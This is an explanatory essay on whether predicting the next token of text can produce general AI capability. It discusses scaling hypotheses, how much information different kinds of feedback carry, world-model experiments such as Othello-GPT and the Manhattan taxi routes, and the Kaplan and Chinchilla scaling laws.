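# Predicting language as a route to general AI, and the training tasks that might match it

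## The claim and the conditions a training task must meet

Language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, get most of their abilities from guessing the next piece of a text from everything that comes before it. Some researchers think that enough of this training leads to general capability, meaning the ability to do most of the intellectual work people do, including work the model wasn't specifically trained for. Others favor different exercises, such as competing against other agents, predicting video or controlling a robot. All of these exercises are training tasks. A training task consists of a score that training improves and the data or environment that supplies the examples. Researchers disagree about whether predicting text is special among such tasks or just happens to be the one people have developed furthest.

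Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At every position, the model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary. Training then adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside the network, often hundreds of billions of them) to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This reduces the loss, which is the average surprise at the true next token. Measured in bits, the surprise is log₂(1/p), where p is the probability the model gave that token. The surprise is one bit for a token given a probability of 50% and zero for a token given 100%. Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, gives an example in issue 156 of the *Alignment Newsletter* (2021). With an alphabet of 64 characters, an untrained model gives each one a probability of 1/64, for a loss of 6 bits. Learning that spaces and vowels are common brings the loss down to 4 or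 5 bits, and by about 2 bits the model has learned a good deal of grammar.

Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of training. For language models, it consists of predicting the next token in a very large body of text. In reinforcement learning, the system tries something, such as a move in a game or a written solution to a problem, and receives a reward if the outcome is good. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, for how the loss falls as the model, the data or the computation grows.

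### From architectures to tasks

In May 2020, OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as its predecessor. It was trained only to predict the next word in internet text, but it could pick up new tasks from a few examples in its input. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the essayist Gwern Branwen used this result to argue that intelligence comes from simple learning algorithms applied to varied experience at a large enough scale.

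GPT-3 is a Transformer, a network architecture in which the processing of each token can draw directly on all the tokens before it. A natural question was whether the gains from size depended on this architecture. In a LessWrong forum thread that year, *Probability that other architectures will scale as well as Transformers?*, someone asked how likely it was that many other architectures would also get substantially better with size within five years.

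Shah answered that he didn't understand the forum's focus on architecture, and offered two hypotheses instead. According to the weak scaling hypothesis, performance on any unsolved task will improve if researchers give the model more capacity and data and tune the existing learning algorithm to use them. He thought this was fairly uncontroversial, apart from odd cases like repeatedly widening a one-layer network.

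The strong scaling hypothesis is the one that leads to general AI. It holds that there is a sufficiently difficult task, and a known architecture for it, such that:

1. "solving" the task would lead to artificial general intelligence;
2. it is conceptually easy to increase the architecture's capacity;
3. it is easy to get more data for the task;
4. scaling up (a) the capacity and (b) the data will solve the task "on some not-crazy timescale and resource-scale".

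Shah called the second part trivial. Engineers can add or widen layers in nearly any network without a new idea. He rated 4a as hard, since a larger network is no use if its performance barely improves, but he expected several designs to pass, including pre-Transformer recurrent networks, which read a sequence step by step and carry a running memory. He thought tasks that satisfy parts 1, 3 and 4b together were scarce, and that OpenAI's big contribution was to believe, and then demonstrate, that predicting language might be one. He knew of no other such task, "though multiagent environments are a candidate". The questioner came to agree, and said it would have been better to ask about architectures together with their training setups.

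He didn't explain why such tasks are scarce, but a likely reason is that the requirements conflict. Work that calls on the whole of a person's intelligence tends to be slow and to leave few records that a machine could learn from, while tasks with endless, easily produced examples tend to be narrow, like board games. Text is unusual because people wrote down an enormous amount of the first kind of work, for their own reasons, and put it online.

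Five years on, Shah's guess about architecture looks good. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared Transformers with xLSTM, a modern recurrent design, across 672 training runs, using models of 80 million to 7 billion parameters and 2 billion to 2 trillion tokens of data. Both designs improved along power laws, and xLSTM reached a lower loss for the same computation over almost five orders of magnitude. However, the Transformers followed the Llama 2 design of 2023, and 7 billion parameters is small compared with the leading models. Architecture still matters. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* estimates that the gain from the Transformer itself was equivalent to 10 to 50 times the computation at large scale. A factor of 50 can decide whether a project is affordable, so architecture bears on the fourth part through its effect on price.

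"Task" also has to cover the data as well as the scoring rule. Shah's newsletter argues that the objective of predicting the next word has relatively little effect on what the trained model is like, and that the dataset matters much more. A commenter there estimates that the choice of objective contributes tens of bits and the dataset millions. For example, predicting the next token in a log of random dice rolls has the same formal objective as predicting the next token in an encyclopedia, but nobody expects training on the dice rolls to produce general capability.

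### Three conditions, and a way to fail each

If capacity is assumed, the strong hypothesis reduces to three conditions on a training task. The difficulty condition is that doing the task extremely well would require general capability. The data condition is that more training examples are easy to get. The scaling condition is that larger models and more data achieve the needed performance within a feasible cost and time.

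A chess program can generate as many games as it needs by playing itself, and it can become far stronger than human champions on affordable hardware. Chess fails only the difficulty condition, because perfect play requires nothing beyond chess. One commenter in the LessWrong thread agreed that the task matters more than the architecture, but expected both text and video games to lead to the same universally useful skills, given enough data and computation. The evidence from single games points the other way. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Toby Ord recalls that one DeepMind agent played Go better than any person and yet could not have given a child a game of tic-tac-toe, and that training on one Atari game usually interfered with learning another. But the commenter also imagined combining hundreds or thousands of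 games, which is a different task from playing any one of them.

Suppose the task is to predict what an excellent surgical team will decide next, in any operation, from everything its members have seen and said so far. Doing this extremely well would require knowledge of anatomy, physical intuition, an understanding of the patient's wishes and of the colleagues in the room, and the judgment to handle complications that no textbook covers. Assume that the task therefore meets the difficulty condition, and that models would improve steadily if they had enough examples. Few such examples exist, and each new one requires an operation, a full recording and permission to use it. In AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), an interview about a forecast based mainly on when the necessary computation would become affordable, Ajeya Cotra raised the general worry that data and environments might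 still be the bottleneck after that point.

A free and accurate simulator of working life would fail the scaling condition as a training task. It would place a system in a profession at age 25, run for forty years, and at retirement report only whether the career was successful. Succeeding at any profession on offer would surely take general capability, and the supply of careers would be unlimited, but the system would learn very little from each one.

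### Density of feedback

The amount of information a training example can provide has a calculable limit. An untrained model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has a 1 in 100,000 chance of picking the right one, so seeing the right one provides log₂(100,000), or about 16.6 bits. A game that ends in a win or a loss provides at most one bit, however long it lasts.

Even that one bit is only available when the odds are level. Dwarkesh Patel's *Bits per sample* sets out the comparison. If a model has probability p of producing the correct answer, then being shown the answer gives it −log₂ p bits. Being told only "right" or "wrong" gives it, on average, −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p) bits. Patel's example is the sentence "The sky is". In prediction, the untrained model sees "blue" and gets its 16.6 bits at once. In trial and error it guesses "halcyon", hears that this is wrong, guesses again, and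 on average learns about 0.00018 bits per guess. At p = 0.5 the two methods are level, and above that trial and error comes out ahead. But by the usual scaling laws each tenfold improvement in p costs a similar amount of computation, so a learner that starts from nothing spends nearly all its training in the region where trial and error teaches almost nothing. (Self-play, where a system's opponent is a copy of itself, is a partial way out, since evenly matched opponents keep the odds near 50%.)

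Long attempts reduce the information per token further. Ord estimates that a token still offers about 3 bits late in pretraining, once the model can guess most of what is coming. When a language model learns by reinforcement to solve hard problems, it may write 10,000 tokens before it receives its one bit, or perhaps a million on the longest tasks. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* counts 5.3 million attempts in the training of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and so at most 5.3 million bits. At 3 bits per token, pretraining could offer as much in under two million tokens, roughly the length of a dozen novels.

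Ord guesses that a task taking a person an hour and a half requires a million tokens of output. If tokens scale in proportion to hours, a simulated career of 80,000 working hours would take about 53 billion tokens. Ten trillion tokens, roughly Ord's figure for GPT-4's training data, would cover fewer than 200 such careers and therefore provide fewer than 200 bits.

Upper limits of this kind can mislead, as Ord says. A model may not learn all the available information, and much of that information isn't useful, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment online. Text also doesn't have the highest raw information density. In a set of lecture slides, LeCun (2022) says that predicting video frames provides millions of bits per sample, compared with "a few bits for some samples" for pure reinforcement learning, but many of those millions may describe details like the flicker of leaves.

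Beren Millidge argues in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) that a reward for success, though it carries few bits, carries information about exactly what the trainers want, while most of the information from pretraining is noise for any one task. An experiment in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, by Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), fits this well. They started with a language model of about 7 billion parameters that solved 76% of a set of grade-school maths problems, and let training change just 13 numbers, or 26 bytes. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 91%, while training on worked solutions with the same 13 numbers raised it to 83%.

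Nobody can store grade-school mathematics in 26 bytes, so the model must already have had the ability, and the paper mentions that this family of models may have seen similar problems in pretraining. Millidge likewise argues that a few accurate bits can redirect a capable model but can't teach a language from scratch, and that extra parameters have nothing to store when so little information comes in. Sparse feedback therefore counts most heavily against a task that has to build general capability from nothing, and much less against one that builds on what the model learned from another task.

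### What "uniquely suitable" could mean

The claim that text prediction is uniquely suitable has at least three readings, and they need different evidence.

The claim could mean that no other task would ever work, but Shah's answer doesn't go that far. In 2020 he wrote that predicting language "might" meet the conditions, and that he knew of no other task that did. One other task that succeeded would refute the stronger claim. Children are at least hard to reconcile with it, since they reach general capability on a tiny fraction of the words that GPT-3 processed. But they also start with whatever evolution supplied, and nobody knows how to write down a child's training task. Some researchers doubt that text meets the conditions at all. According to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, Yann LeCun said before leaving Meta that scaling language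 models will not by itself produce human-level AI. Whether he is right doesn't depend on whether another task meets the conditions.

A weaker, historical reading is that predicting text was the first task to take models a long way toward general capability. This is much easier to defend, but we can infer little from it about other tasks unless somebody has spent comparable money and effort on them. It is also unclear how much of the credit should go to predicting text, because since about 2024, as Ord describes, developers have put their pretrained models through large amounts of reinforcement learning, and the results come from both kinds of training.

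Text may simply be the cheapest task that works. Several tasks could meet the difficulty condition, and text would still be the cheapest because people have already done the expensive work of noticing what matters and writing it down. But prices change as simulators and cameras improve, and the stock of human writing is finite. A task that costs ten times as much as text is a poor choice while there is text left to train on, but it may be the best one available afterwards.

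## Predicting text: does doing it well require general ability?

Before asking whether text prediction is the training task that needs the fewest resources, we need to know whether it works at all. We therefore start with the difficulty condition, which is that predicting text extremely well would require general capability. Whether this holds depends heavily on what counts as "extremely well", and to define that we need to know what the loss measures.

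Take a text of N tokens, x₁ to x_N, and a model that gives each token a probability q based on everything before it. The loss is

L = −(1/N) Σ log₂ q(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where the sum runs over all N positions. This is the average surprise, and its technical name is cross-entropy. Over a very large sample of text it has two components:

cross-entropy = entropy of the text + the model's excess.

The entropy is the surprise that would remain even for a predictor that knew the true probability of every continuation. Training can't remove it, because writers could often have chosen another word. The excess above the entropy, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero only if the model's probabilities match the true ones everywhere. Nobody knows the exact entropy of web text, so we can't say exactly how much excess the best models still have.

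The same number tells us how small a file the text would fit into. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have a copy of the model. The sender takes the interval from 0 to 1 and gives every possible first token a slice as wide as its probability. The sender keeps the slice for the actual first token, divides that slice among the possible second tokens, and carries on to the end. The width of the final slice is the product of all the probabilities, and it takes about log₂(1/w) bits to name a point inside a slice of width w. That is the total surprise, to within a couple of bits for the whole text. The receiver runs the same model and reads the tokens back off the point. At 3 bits per token, a million tokens fit into 375 kilobytes, while the plain text would take about 4 megabytes. (The receiver does need the model, which is far larger than the saving on any one book.)

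Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its former chief scientist, has said that compression was one of the company's two big initial ideas. In a conversation with Nvidia's Jensen Huang, transcribed as *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he recalled an early sign that the idea might work. OpenAI had trained a small recurrent network to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, and one of its neurons turned out to track whether the review was positive. The network wasn't trained to detect sentiment, but doing so helped it predict the next character.

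### What is in the last bits

*The Scaling Hypothesis* argues for general capability by tracing what a model learns as its loss falls. Learning letter frequencies and grammar, as in Shah's example, first brings the loss down to about 2 bits per character. The remaining gains are rare and difficult. A model that always gets "he" and "she" right gains less than 0.02 bits per character over one that guesses. Remembering that a character is dead, or that ice cream in a freezer doesn't melt, lowers the loss by less than a ten-thousandth of a bit.

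Branwen estimates that people predict text at about 0.7 bits per character. He argues that a model that hasn't reached that level still lacks everything we would call understanding, including a grasp of causality, common sense, and the motives of a dozen people scheming at a dinner party. Once a model has learned the easy regularities, only reasoning can lower its loss further.

Sutskever's example is a detective novel. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone together and names the murderer. All the difficulty in predicting that name is in working out who did it, and a model that can predict it has followed the clues.

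But a model might also succeed by a shallow route, such as having read a review of the book. Leo Gao (2021), in *Thoughts on the Alignment Implications of Scaling Language Models*, explains why shallow routes could become impractical. A model of Wikipedia could work with correlations between words, with the things that the articles describe and the people who describe them, or with every particle on Earth. All three could produce the same articles, and for Wikipedia alone the correlations are the easiest to learn. If a large number of tweets is added, the word-level model has to learn them almost from scratch, apart from some grammar, while the model of people and things can reuse most of what it has. With each new kind of text, the amount to learn grows faster for a model of word correlations than for a model of the people and things behind the text.

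Gao thinks language is especially good for this because it expresses abstract ideas compactly and with little noise. A trial transcript is mostly about the trial, without the wood grain and fabric that fill most of an image of the courtroom. But text is also filtered through people's perceptions and beliefs, and it is often easier to model what people think about a phenomenon than the phenomenon itself. Gao presents all this as intuition, with little experimental evidence either way.

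In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (April 2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued that a model can get better at predicting human text by becoming more capable than the people who wrote it. Anyone can multiply two large primes and write down the product followed by the primes, but predicting the primes from the product requires factoring it. Researchers write the results section of a paper by reporting what they observed, whereas a predictor has to anticipate what the experiment found. People also make mistakes effortlessly, but predicting exactly which mistake someone will make takes detailed knowledge of how they think.

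Yudkowsky concluded that the training task is harder than being an actual human. Some commenters objected that neither has a fixed difficulty. People also predict things all their lives, such as what they are about to see, and nobody does it perfectly. Predicting web text almost perfectly is harder than functioning as a typical person, but predicting it moderately well may not be. This objection doesn't affect the more modest claim that the loss keeps rewarding improvement after a model has reached human level.

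I don't think the factoring example shows that predicting text well requires general ability, however. Factoring, like perfect chess, is very hard but very narrow. The example also shows that perfect prediction is out of reach, since no practical model will factor every large number on the internet. "Extremely well" must therefore mean less than perfectly, so it matters which abilities a model acquires as its prediction error falls, and in what order.

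### Rare skills hardly move the average

A fairly short detective novel has about 100,000 tokens, and the murderer's name, when it is revealed, is one of them. Suppose there are ten suspects. A model that can't follow the plot gives the right name a probability of 0.1, while a model that can follow it gives 0.9. The loss on that token falls from 3.32 bits to 0.15, a saving of 3.17 bits, or about 0.00003 bits per token averaged over the novel. If the average loss is around 3 bits per token, identifying the murderer reduces it by roughly one part in 100,000.

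If one token in twenty is a comma, and the model raises the probability it gives each one from 0.50 to 0.55, the average loss falls by about 0.007 bits, ignoring any effect on the other tokens. That is more than 200 times the reduction from solving the murder.

Models therefore tend to learn rare, valuable skills last. Gao notes that a grammatical paragraph full of false statements gets a much lower loss than a true one with bad grammar. In the pessimistic scenario, a model memorizes the name of every town on Earth and learns to reproduce human typos before it makes any progress on logic, and no affordable model ever gets past that stage. Branwen had the same worry about his own argument, and said he had not found it convincing until GPT-3 appeared. A model with a low enough loss would obviously have to be intelligent, but it was not obvious that training would reach that loss in practice.

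One point against the pessimistic scenario is that the tiny saving per token adds up. In ten trillion tokens, a skill needed once in 100,000 comes up 100 million times and saves about 40 megabytes of compressed text. Learning the skill is worthwhile if the network can store it in less space than that. Branwen makes a similar point that a table of memorized sums is simpler than a general method of arithmetic at first, but becomes more complex than the method once the data contains enough sums.

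The other is that rare skills overlap. Solving a murder, debugging a program and finding the flaw in a contract all involve keeping track of what is known and ruling things out. If a thousand such skills each save 0.00003 bits, learning what they have in common can contribute to a total saving of 0.03 bits, more than the saving from commas. The common part is also close to what we mean by general capability. So the case for text depends on how much these skills share, and we can't work that out from the formula for the loss. If they share little, a model will learn them one by one, in order of how often they come up.

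### People lose to small models

In *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022), Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people were consistently worse at predicting text than even GPT-2-large, a 2019 model with under a billion parameters. They ran two experiments on OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, and people did worse in both. One measured how often the first guess was right. The other measured perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the loss in bits, or roughly the number of equally likely options the predictor is choosing between. These results cast doubt on the impression, given by Branwen's benchmark of 0.7 bits, that a model that predicts text as well as people do must understand as much as they do.

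Nobody thinks GPT-2-large had general capability, and it could barely keep a story straight for a page. It still beat people at next-token prediction because they do worse on thousands of small predictions, such as whether a comma or an "and" comes next, which of three synonyms a journalist prefers, or how a cookie notice continues. People would name the murderer in a detective novel more often, but there is only one murderer per novel. Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan add, in *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024), that language models may also do better because they store more general knowledge than people have, and that a model can be superhuman at this task and still be bad at planning.

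This rules out human-level average loss as the threshold for general ability, and nobody has a better number. It doesn't refute the argument about the limit, because Branwen's condition is that the model predicts as well as you could "for every string", including the murderer's name, and GPT-2-large was far from meeting it. But training optimizes the average over all strings, and a model can beat people on that average while still losing to them wherever thinking matters.

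### Do predictors learn what lies behind the text?

A model might reach a low loss with a huge collection of shallow regularities, or with a world model, an internal representation that lets it predict how a situation will develop. People who call language models "just next-token predictors" usually assume they have only the shallow regularities. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues that this confuses what shaped a system with what the system does. Evolution shaped human brains for reproduction, but someone doing a sum isn't thinking about reproduction. The essay also cites Anthropic's work on how Claude predicts line breaks. Claude counts its position in the line by representing it as a point on a helix in a six-dimensional space, and it compares counts by rotating such curves.

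Web text is too messy for anyone to write down the correct world model and check whether a language model has learned it. Researchers therefore use small worlds whose rules they know completely.

The best-known case is Othello-GPT, by Kenneth Li and colleagues. Othello players place discs on an 8-by-8 board, and a game can be written as a list of at most 60 moves. The researchers trained a Transformer to predict the next move from such lists, without showing it a board or the rules. It learned to make legal moves. The researchers could recover the board position with a probe, a small separate model that reads information out of a network's internal activity. When they changed the network's internal representation of the board, its predicted moves changed accordingly.

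Legal moves can be weak evidence that a model has learned how a game works. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which play continues until the board is full. A model that picks columns at random uses no information about the board, yet more than 99% of its moves are legal because columns are rarely full. The paper proves that a model has recovered the rules of its world if its next-token predictions are exactly right in every state, but predictions that are almost always right don't guarantee this. This is a problem for the perfect-predictor argument, because every real model's predictions are at best almost always right.

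Vafa and colleagues therefore used stricter tests. The model should allow the same continuations after two sequences of moves that lead to the same state, and should be able to tell apart sequences that lead to different states. Two versions of Othello-GPT that looked alike on the usual tests performed differently on these. The version trained on synthetic games did well, and continued to play almost perfectly legal games when the researchers forced unexpected moves on it, while the version trained on championship games failed immediately.

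### A map of Manhattan

Their main experiment used taxi rides. The researchers turned Manhattan into a graph of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, and wrote each ride as an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions. They trained models of 89 million and 1.5 billion parameters to predict the next direction. They trained some models only on shortest routes, some on shortest routes after random changes to street lengths, and some on random walks.

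Nearly 100% of the predicted turns were legal. The model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest path between new pairs of intersections 97% of the time. Despite this apparent knowledge of the map, it mostly failed to treat two routes to the same place as equivalent, scoring 0.10 out of 1. The researchers also forced detours by replacing some of its turns with the legal turn it had assigned the lowest probability. Replacing 1% of turns cut the share of valid routes from 99% to 66%, and replacing 10% cut it to 6%. The map they reconstructed from routes generated by the model trained on random walks had streets pointing in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist.

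For two years this was the standard example of excellent prediction despite an incoherent map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, then examined the networks' internal activity and found that the random-walk model had a very good map. They could identify 99.6% of the intersections from its activity with at least 90% accuracy. When they edited the model's internal representation of its position, it made the right turn for the new location in 93% of cases, compared with 0% without the edit and 8% after an edit with random intersections.

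The model goes wrong when it loses track of its position. It stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns, and on long, unusual rides the signal for the current position becomes so weak that the pattern for a different intersection takes over. The model then makes a turn that would be legal somewhere else. When Beckmann and colleagues kept reinforcing the correct position, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and success on detours rose from 63% to 72%. Some errors remained, so losing track of position may not be the whole explanation.

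The models trained on shortest routes get no such rescue. Their maps really are poor.

| Training routes | Training tokens | Same place, same continuations (1 is perfect) | Valid routes with forced detours at 10% of turns | Intersections identified reliably |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 120 million | 0.10 | 6% | 12.7% |
| Shortest, with altered street lengths | 1.7 billion | 0.05 | 4% | 17.1% |
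| Random walks | 4.7 billion | 0.50 | 100% | 99.6% |

*The last column comes from Beckmann and colleagues, the others from Vafa and colleagues.*

The random-walk model also had the most data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of random walks. But Othello shows the same pattern, with models learning more from synthetic games than from championship games. Experts avoid most of the situations that would reveal the rules, just as a driver who always takes the best route never learns where the other streets go. This is mildly encouraging for training on web text, which contains plenty of wandering, error and correction along with polished work.

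### Kepler without Newton

Orbits are a harder test because the world model is a physical law. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a Transformer with 109 million parameters on the resulting 20 billion tokens of planetary positions. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999 on solar systems it hadn't seen (1 would be perfect).

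Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits, by fitting ellipses. Isaac Newton explained them with a force that depends on the two masses and the distance between them, F ∝ m₁m₂/r², and the same law worked for problems other than orbits. To test whether the model was more like Kepler or Newton, the researchers trained it further to output the force on each planet, then used a formula-searching program to find a law that fit its answers. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different laws, all wrong. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), which doesn't include the distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law every time from a comparison model that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities.

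They ran a related test on Othello. They gave each trained network small new tasks that depended only on the board, and checked whether it treated identical boards alike and different boards differently. The Transformer trained on 20 million games was no better than an untrained one at treating identical boards alike (0.70 against 0.71), and worse at treating different boards differently (0.62 against 0.84). Networks often lumped together different boards that allowed the same next moves. That is enough for predicting the next move, but it loses other information about the board.

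In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute the failure on orbits to the setup of the original experiment. It divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own token, with no information about which bins were adjacent. After training, the model still represented space too imprecisely to calculate forces, which depend on distance. Liu and colleagues instead used continuous coordinates and added noise during training to stop errors from building up. The Transformer then learned to fit ellipses. When they also restricted it to the most recent positions, it developed internal representations of Newtonian forces.

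A Transformer that predicts orbits can find Newton's law, but it did so only after the researchers limited the history it could use. With a long history, it can predict the next position well by fitting an ellipse, so it can reach a low loss without learning the law. Training favors whatever predicts the training data most easily, which need not be the law that applies elsewhere.

Text has a big advantage over lists of coordinates because people have already worked out the physics and written it down. Newton's law appears in thousands of textbooks, along with derivations and solved problems, and learning the law helps a model predict those pages. But a model can know the law in the context of a textbook and still ignore it elsewhere. In the 2024 study, Vafa and colleagues gave GPT-4 logic puzzles about seating three people. It solved every fully specified puzzle, but when two sets of clues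 left exactly the same arrangements open, it usually gave inconsistent answers about what could follow, scoring 0.21 out of 1. The same gap between solving the task and keeping track of the state appeared in Manhattan. GPT-4 is now an old model, and much stronger ones may do better.

### Prediction and truth

The loss rewards a model for matching what people write, even when it is false. For example, if a web page begins "The cure for Alzheimer's disease is", the best prediction is whatever such pages usually say, perhaps an advertisement for a supplement or an explanation that no cure exists. Even if the network could derive the cure, predicting it here would increase the loss. This hardly matters early in training, because most of a bad model's errors are both false and unlikely to appear in print. Later, some of the remaining gains come from predicting people's misconceptions more accurately.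 Nobody has written down superhuman solutions to open problems, so matching the distribution of existing text does not by itself produce them.

In an interview, Patel raised the idea that prediction can at best match people, and Sutskever rejected it. He said that if the network is smart enough, you can ask it what a person with great insight and wisdom would do. That person doesn't need to have written any of the training data, as long as the model can extrapolate from the people who did. This seems right for moderate extrapolation, like combining the knowledge of a chemist and a lawyer, but I'm less sure about extrapolating much further. Existing text contains little evidence of how a far wiser person would answer an unsolved question, and describing such a person in the prompt may just produce more confident prose. Reinforcement learning is another way for a model to surpass its training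 data, at least where somebody can check the answers.

This objection is mostly about superhuman ability. The difficulty condition requires only the ability to do most of the intellectual work people do, and people with that ability wrote much of the text. A more serious problem is that much practical knowledge never gets written down, and several different accounts of how people think may fit the same text equally well. A scientist can run an experiment to distinguish between two theories that fit the data, but a model that learns from a fixed collection of text can't.

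### Is lower loss more intelligence?

*Minimizing Loss ≠ Maximizing Intelligence* criticizes prediction loss as a training objective. If you want a program that wins at chess and train it to predict the moves in every recorded game, it will learn to play well, but also to play badly and to favor the King's Indian Defense in games from the 1960s. The records take up several gigabytes, while the chess engine Stockfish fits into 3 or 4 megabytes, so at least 99.9% of the information isn't about winning. According to the essay, ordinary text is probably even worse in this respect, and models that learn all of it indiscriminately are likely to improve very little at complicated games they have never seen.

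The chess and comma examples both illustrate waste well. The chess example is weaker as an argument against the difficulty condition, because a model can have general capability and also know a lot of trivia. Predicting bad moves also overlaps somewhat with understanding good ones, since recognizing a trap helps a model predict that a weak player will fall into it. The scaling condition addresses whether the trivia takes up so much capacity that learning the useful part becomes impractical.

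The essay also argues from the "no free lunch" theorem that a general system must be worse than a specialized one at the things we care about. But the theorem, as Vafa and colleagues explain it, averages over every function that could have generated the data, including chaotic ones. The world people write about is much more orderly, and a method that exploits this order can be better at everything we care about. By 2026, systems built on text could do much more than schoolwork, which counts against the essay's pessimism, although their developers had by then also trained them extensively on other objectives.

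### Failures of planning

Critics often say that a model which writes one token at a time can't plan because it can't go back. If each token has a 1% chance of being a fatal mistake, only 37% of 100-token answers will be right. This is a problem with how the model writes. Bachmann and Nagarajan distinguish it from a problem with how the model learns, which is harder to fix by taking more care when generating text.

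During training, the model always sees the correct earlier tokens, even where it would have written something else. This is called teacher forcing. In a small example of how it can go wrong, five roads lead out of a square. Each road passes through several villages, without any forks, and ends at a different town. The text lists the links between neighboring places in a jumbled order, then names a destination, then gives the route. To predict the second village on the route, the model only has to look at the first, which it has just seen, and find the next place along. The same method works for every later village, so the model can predict almost the entire route without using the destination.

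Only choosing the first village requires planning, because the model has to trace the roads to find the one that leads to the right town. Predicting the later villages could have taught the model to trace a road toward a goal, but the trick has made that unnecessary. When the model has to write the route itself, it picks one of the five roads more or less at random and follows it without error, usually to the wrong town.

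If the same route is written backward, starting from the town, every step is a simple lookup, and the model reaches the square without planning. The facts are identical, so the fault lies in this way of learning from language, not in language as data. Bachmann and Nagarajan therefore attribute the failures they study to next-token training and not to the Transformer. They also cite work showing that models can learn some multi-step tasks only when the training text spells out every intermediate step. Other researchers have tried objectives that make the model look further ahead than the next token.

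The data does matter for intermediate steps. People tend to publish a solution and leave out the search that led to it. A finished proof doesn't mention the approaches that failed, and a detective's final speech omits most of the wrong suspects. To learn how to search from text, a model needs text in which people show their working, and there is a lot less of that.

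## Predicting text: the supply of data and the cost of scaling

Even if predicting text extremely well requires general capability, a developer still has to find enough text and pay for the training. Researchers at OpenAI made the first detailed estimate of that price in January 2020, a few months before GPT-3. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained Transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens, and found that the loss fell along power laws. With N for the number of parameters and D for the number of tokens,

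L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076 when only the size of the model limits it, and

L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095 when only the amount of text does.

Doubling the parameters cut the loss by about 5%, and doubling the text cut it by about 6%. These gains were small but dependable, and some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude.

The paper also recommended that a developer with ten times the computation make the model more than five times larger but use less than twice as much text. On that advice, a millionfold increase in computation would require only about 40 times as much text, so the need for data looked easy to meet.

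Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) found that this advice was wrong. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, they trained more than 400 models and concluded that model size and the amount of training text should grow at the same rate. A millionfold increase in computation therefore calls for a thousand times as much text. They traced part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters and should shrink as a run nears its end. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for runs of every length, which made the shorter runs look worse than they should have.

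To test their conclusion, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with the same amount of computation as Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens of text. Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size and was trained on more than four times as much text. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, while Gopher scored 60.0%. Competitive forecasters had expected the best score to reach only 63.4% by June 2023, more than a year after Chinchilla's result.

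The Chinchilla law has the form

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where E estimates the entropy of the text, the second term is the penalty for a finite model, and the third is the penalty for finite data. The published constants turned out to be off. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the training runs from the colors of the dots in a published graph and fitted the law again. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and its constants implied 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla itself had used 20. The corrected law is

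L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366,

measured in nats (one nat is 1.44 bits). It gives a best ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter.

Under this law, halving the excess above the entropy takes about 50 times the computation, enough to train a model with seven times the parameters on seven times the text. But the estimate of the entropy itself changes from 2.44 bits per token with the original constants to 2.62 with the corrected ones. That difference of 0.18 bits is twice the excess that the corrected law predicts for a model trained with 10²⁶ operations.

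Researchers have kept correcting the Chinchilla law. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) reports systematic biases in another of the original fitting methods. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) show that the law makes its largest errors when a model has far too much or too little text for its size, because it treats the two penalties as independent. They raise the sum of the penalties to a power k, so that k = 1 gives back the Chinchilla law. This cut the error for the largest models in their own grid of runs, which they had left out of the fit, from 5.2% to 0.7%. On another team's grid, it cut the error only from 2.5% to 2.3%. At the largest budgets, the two laws recommend ratios of tokens to parameters that differ by a factor of 100, so the figure of 20 tokens per parameter is only a rule of thumb there.

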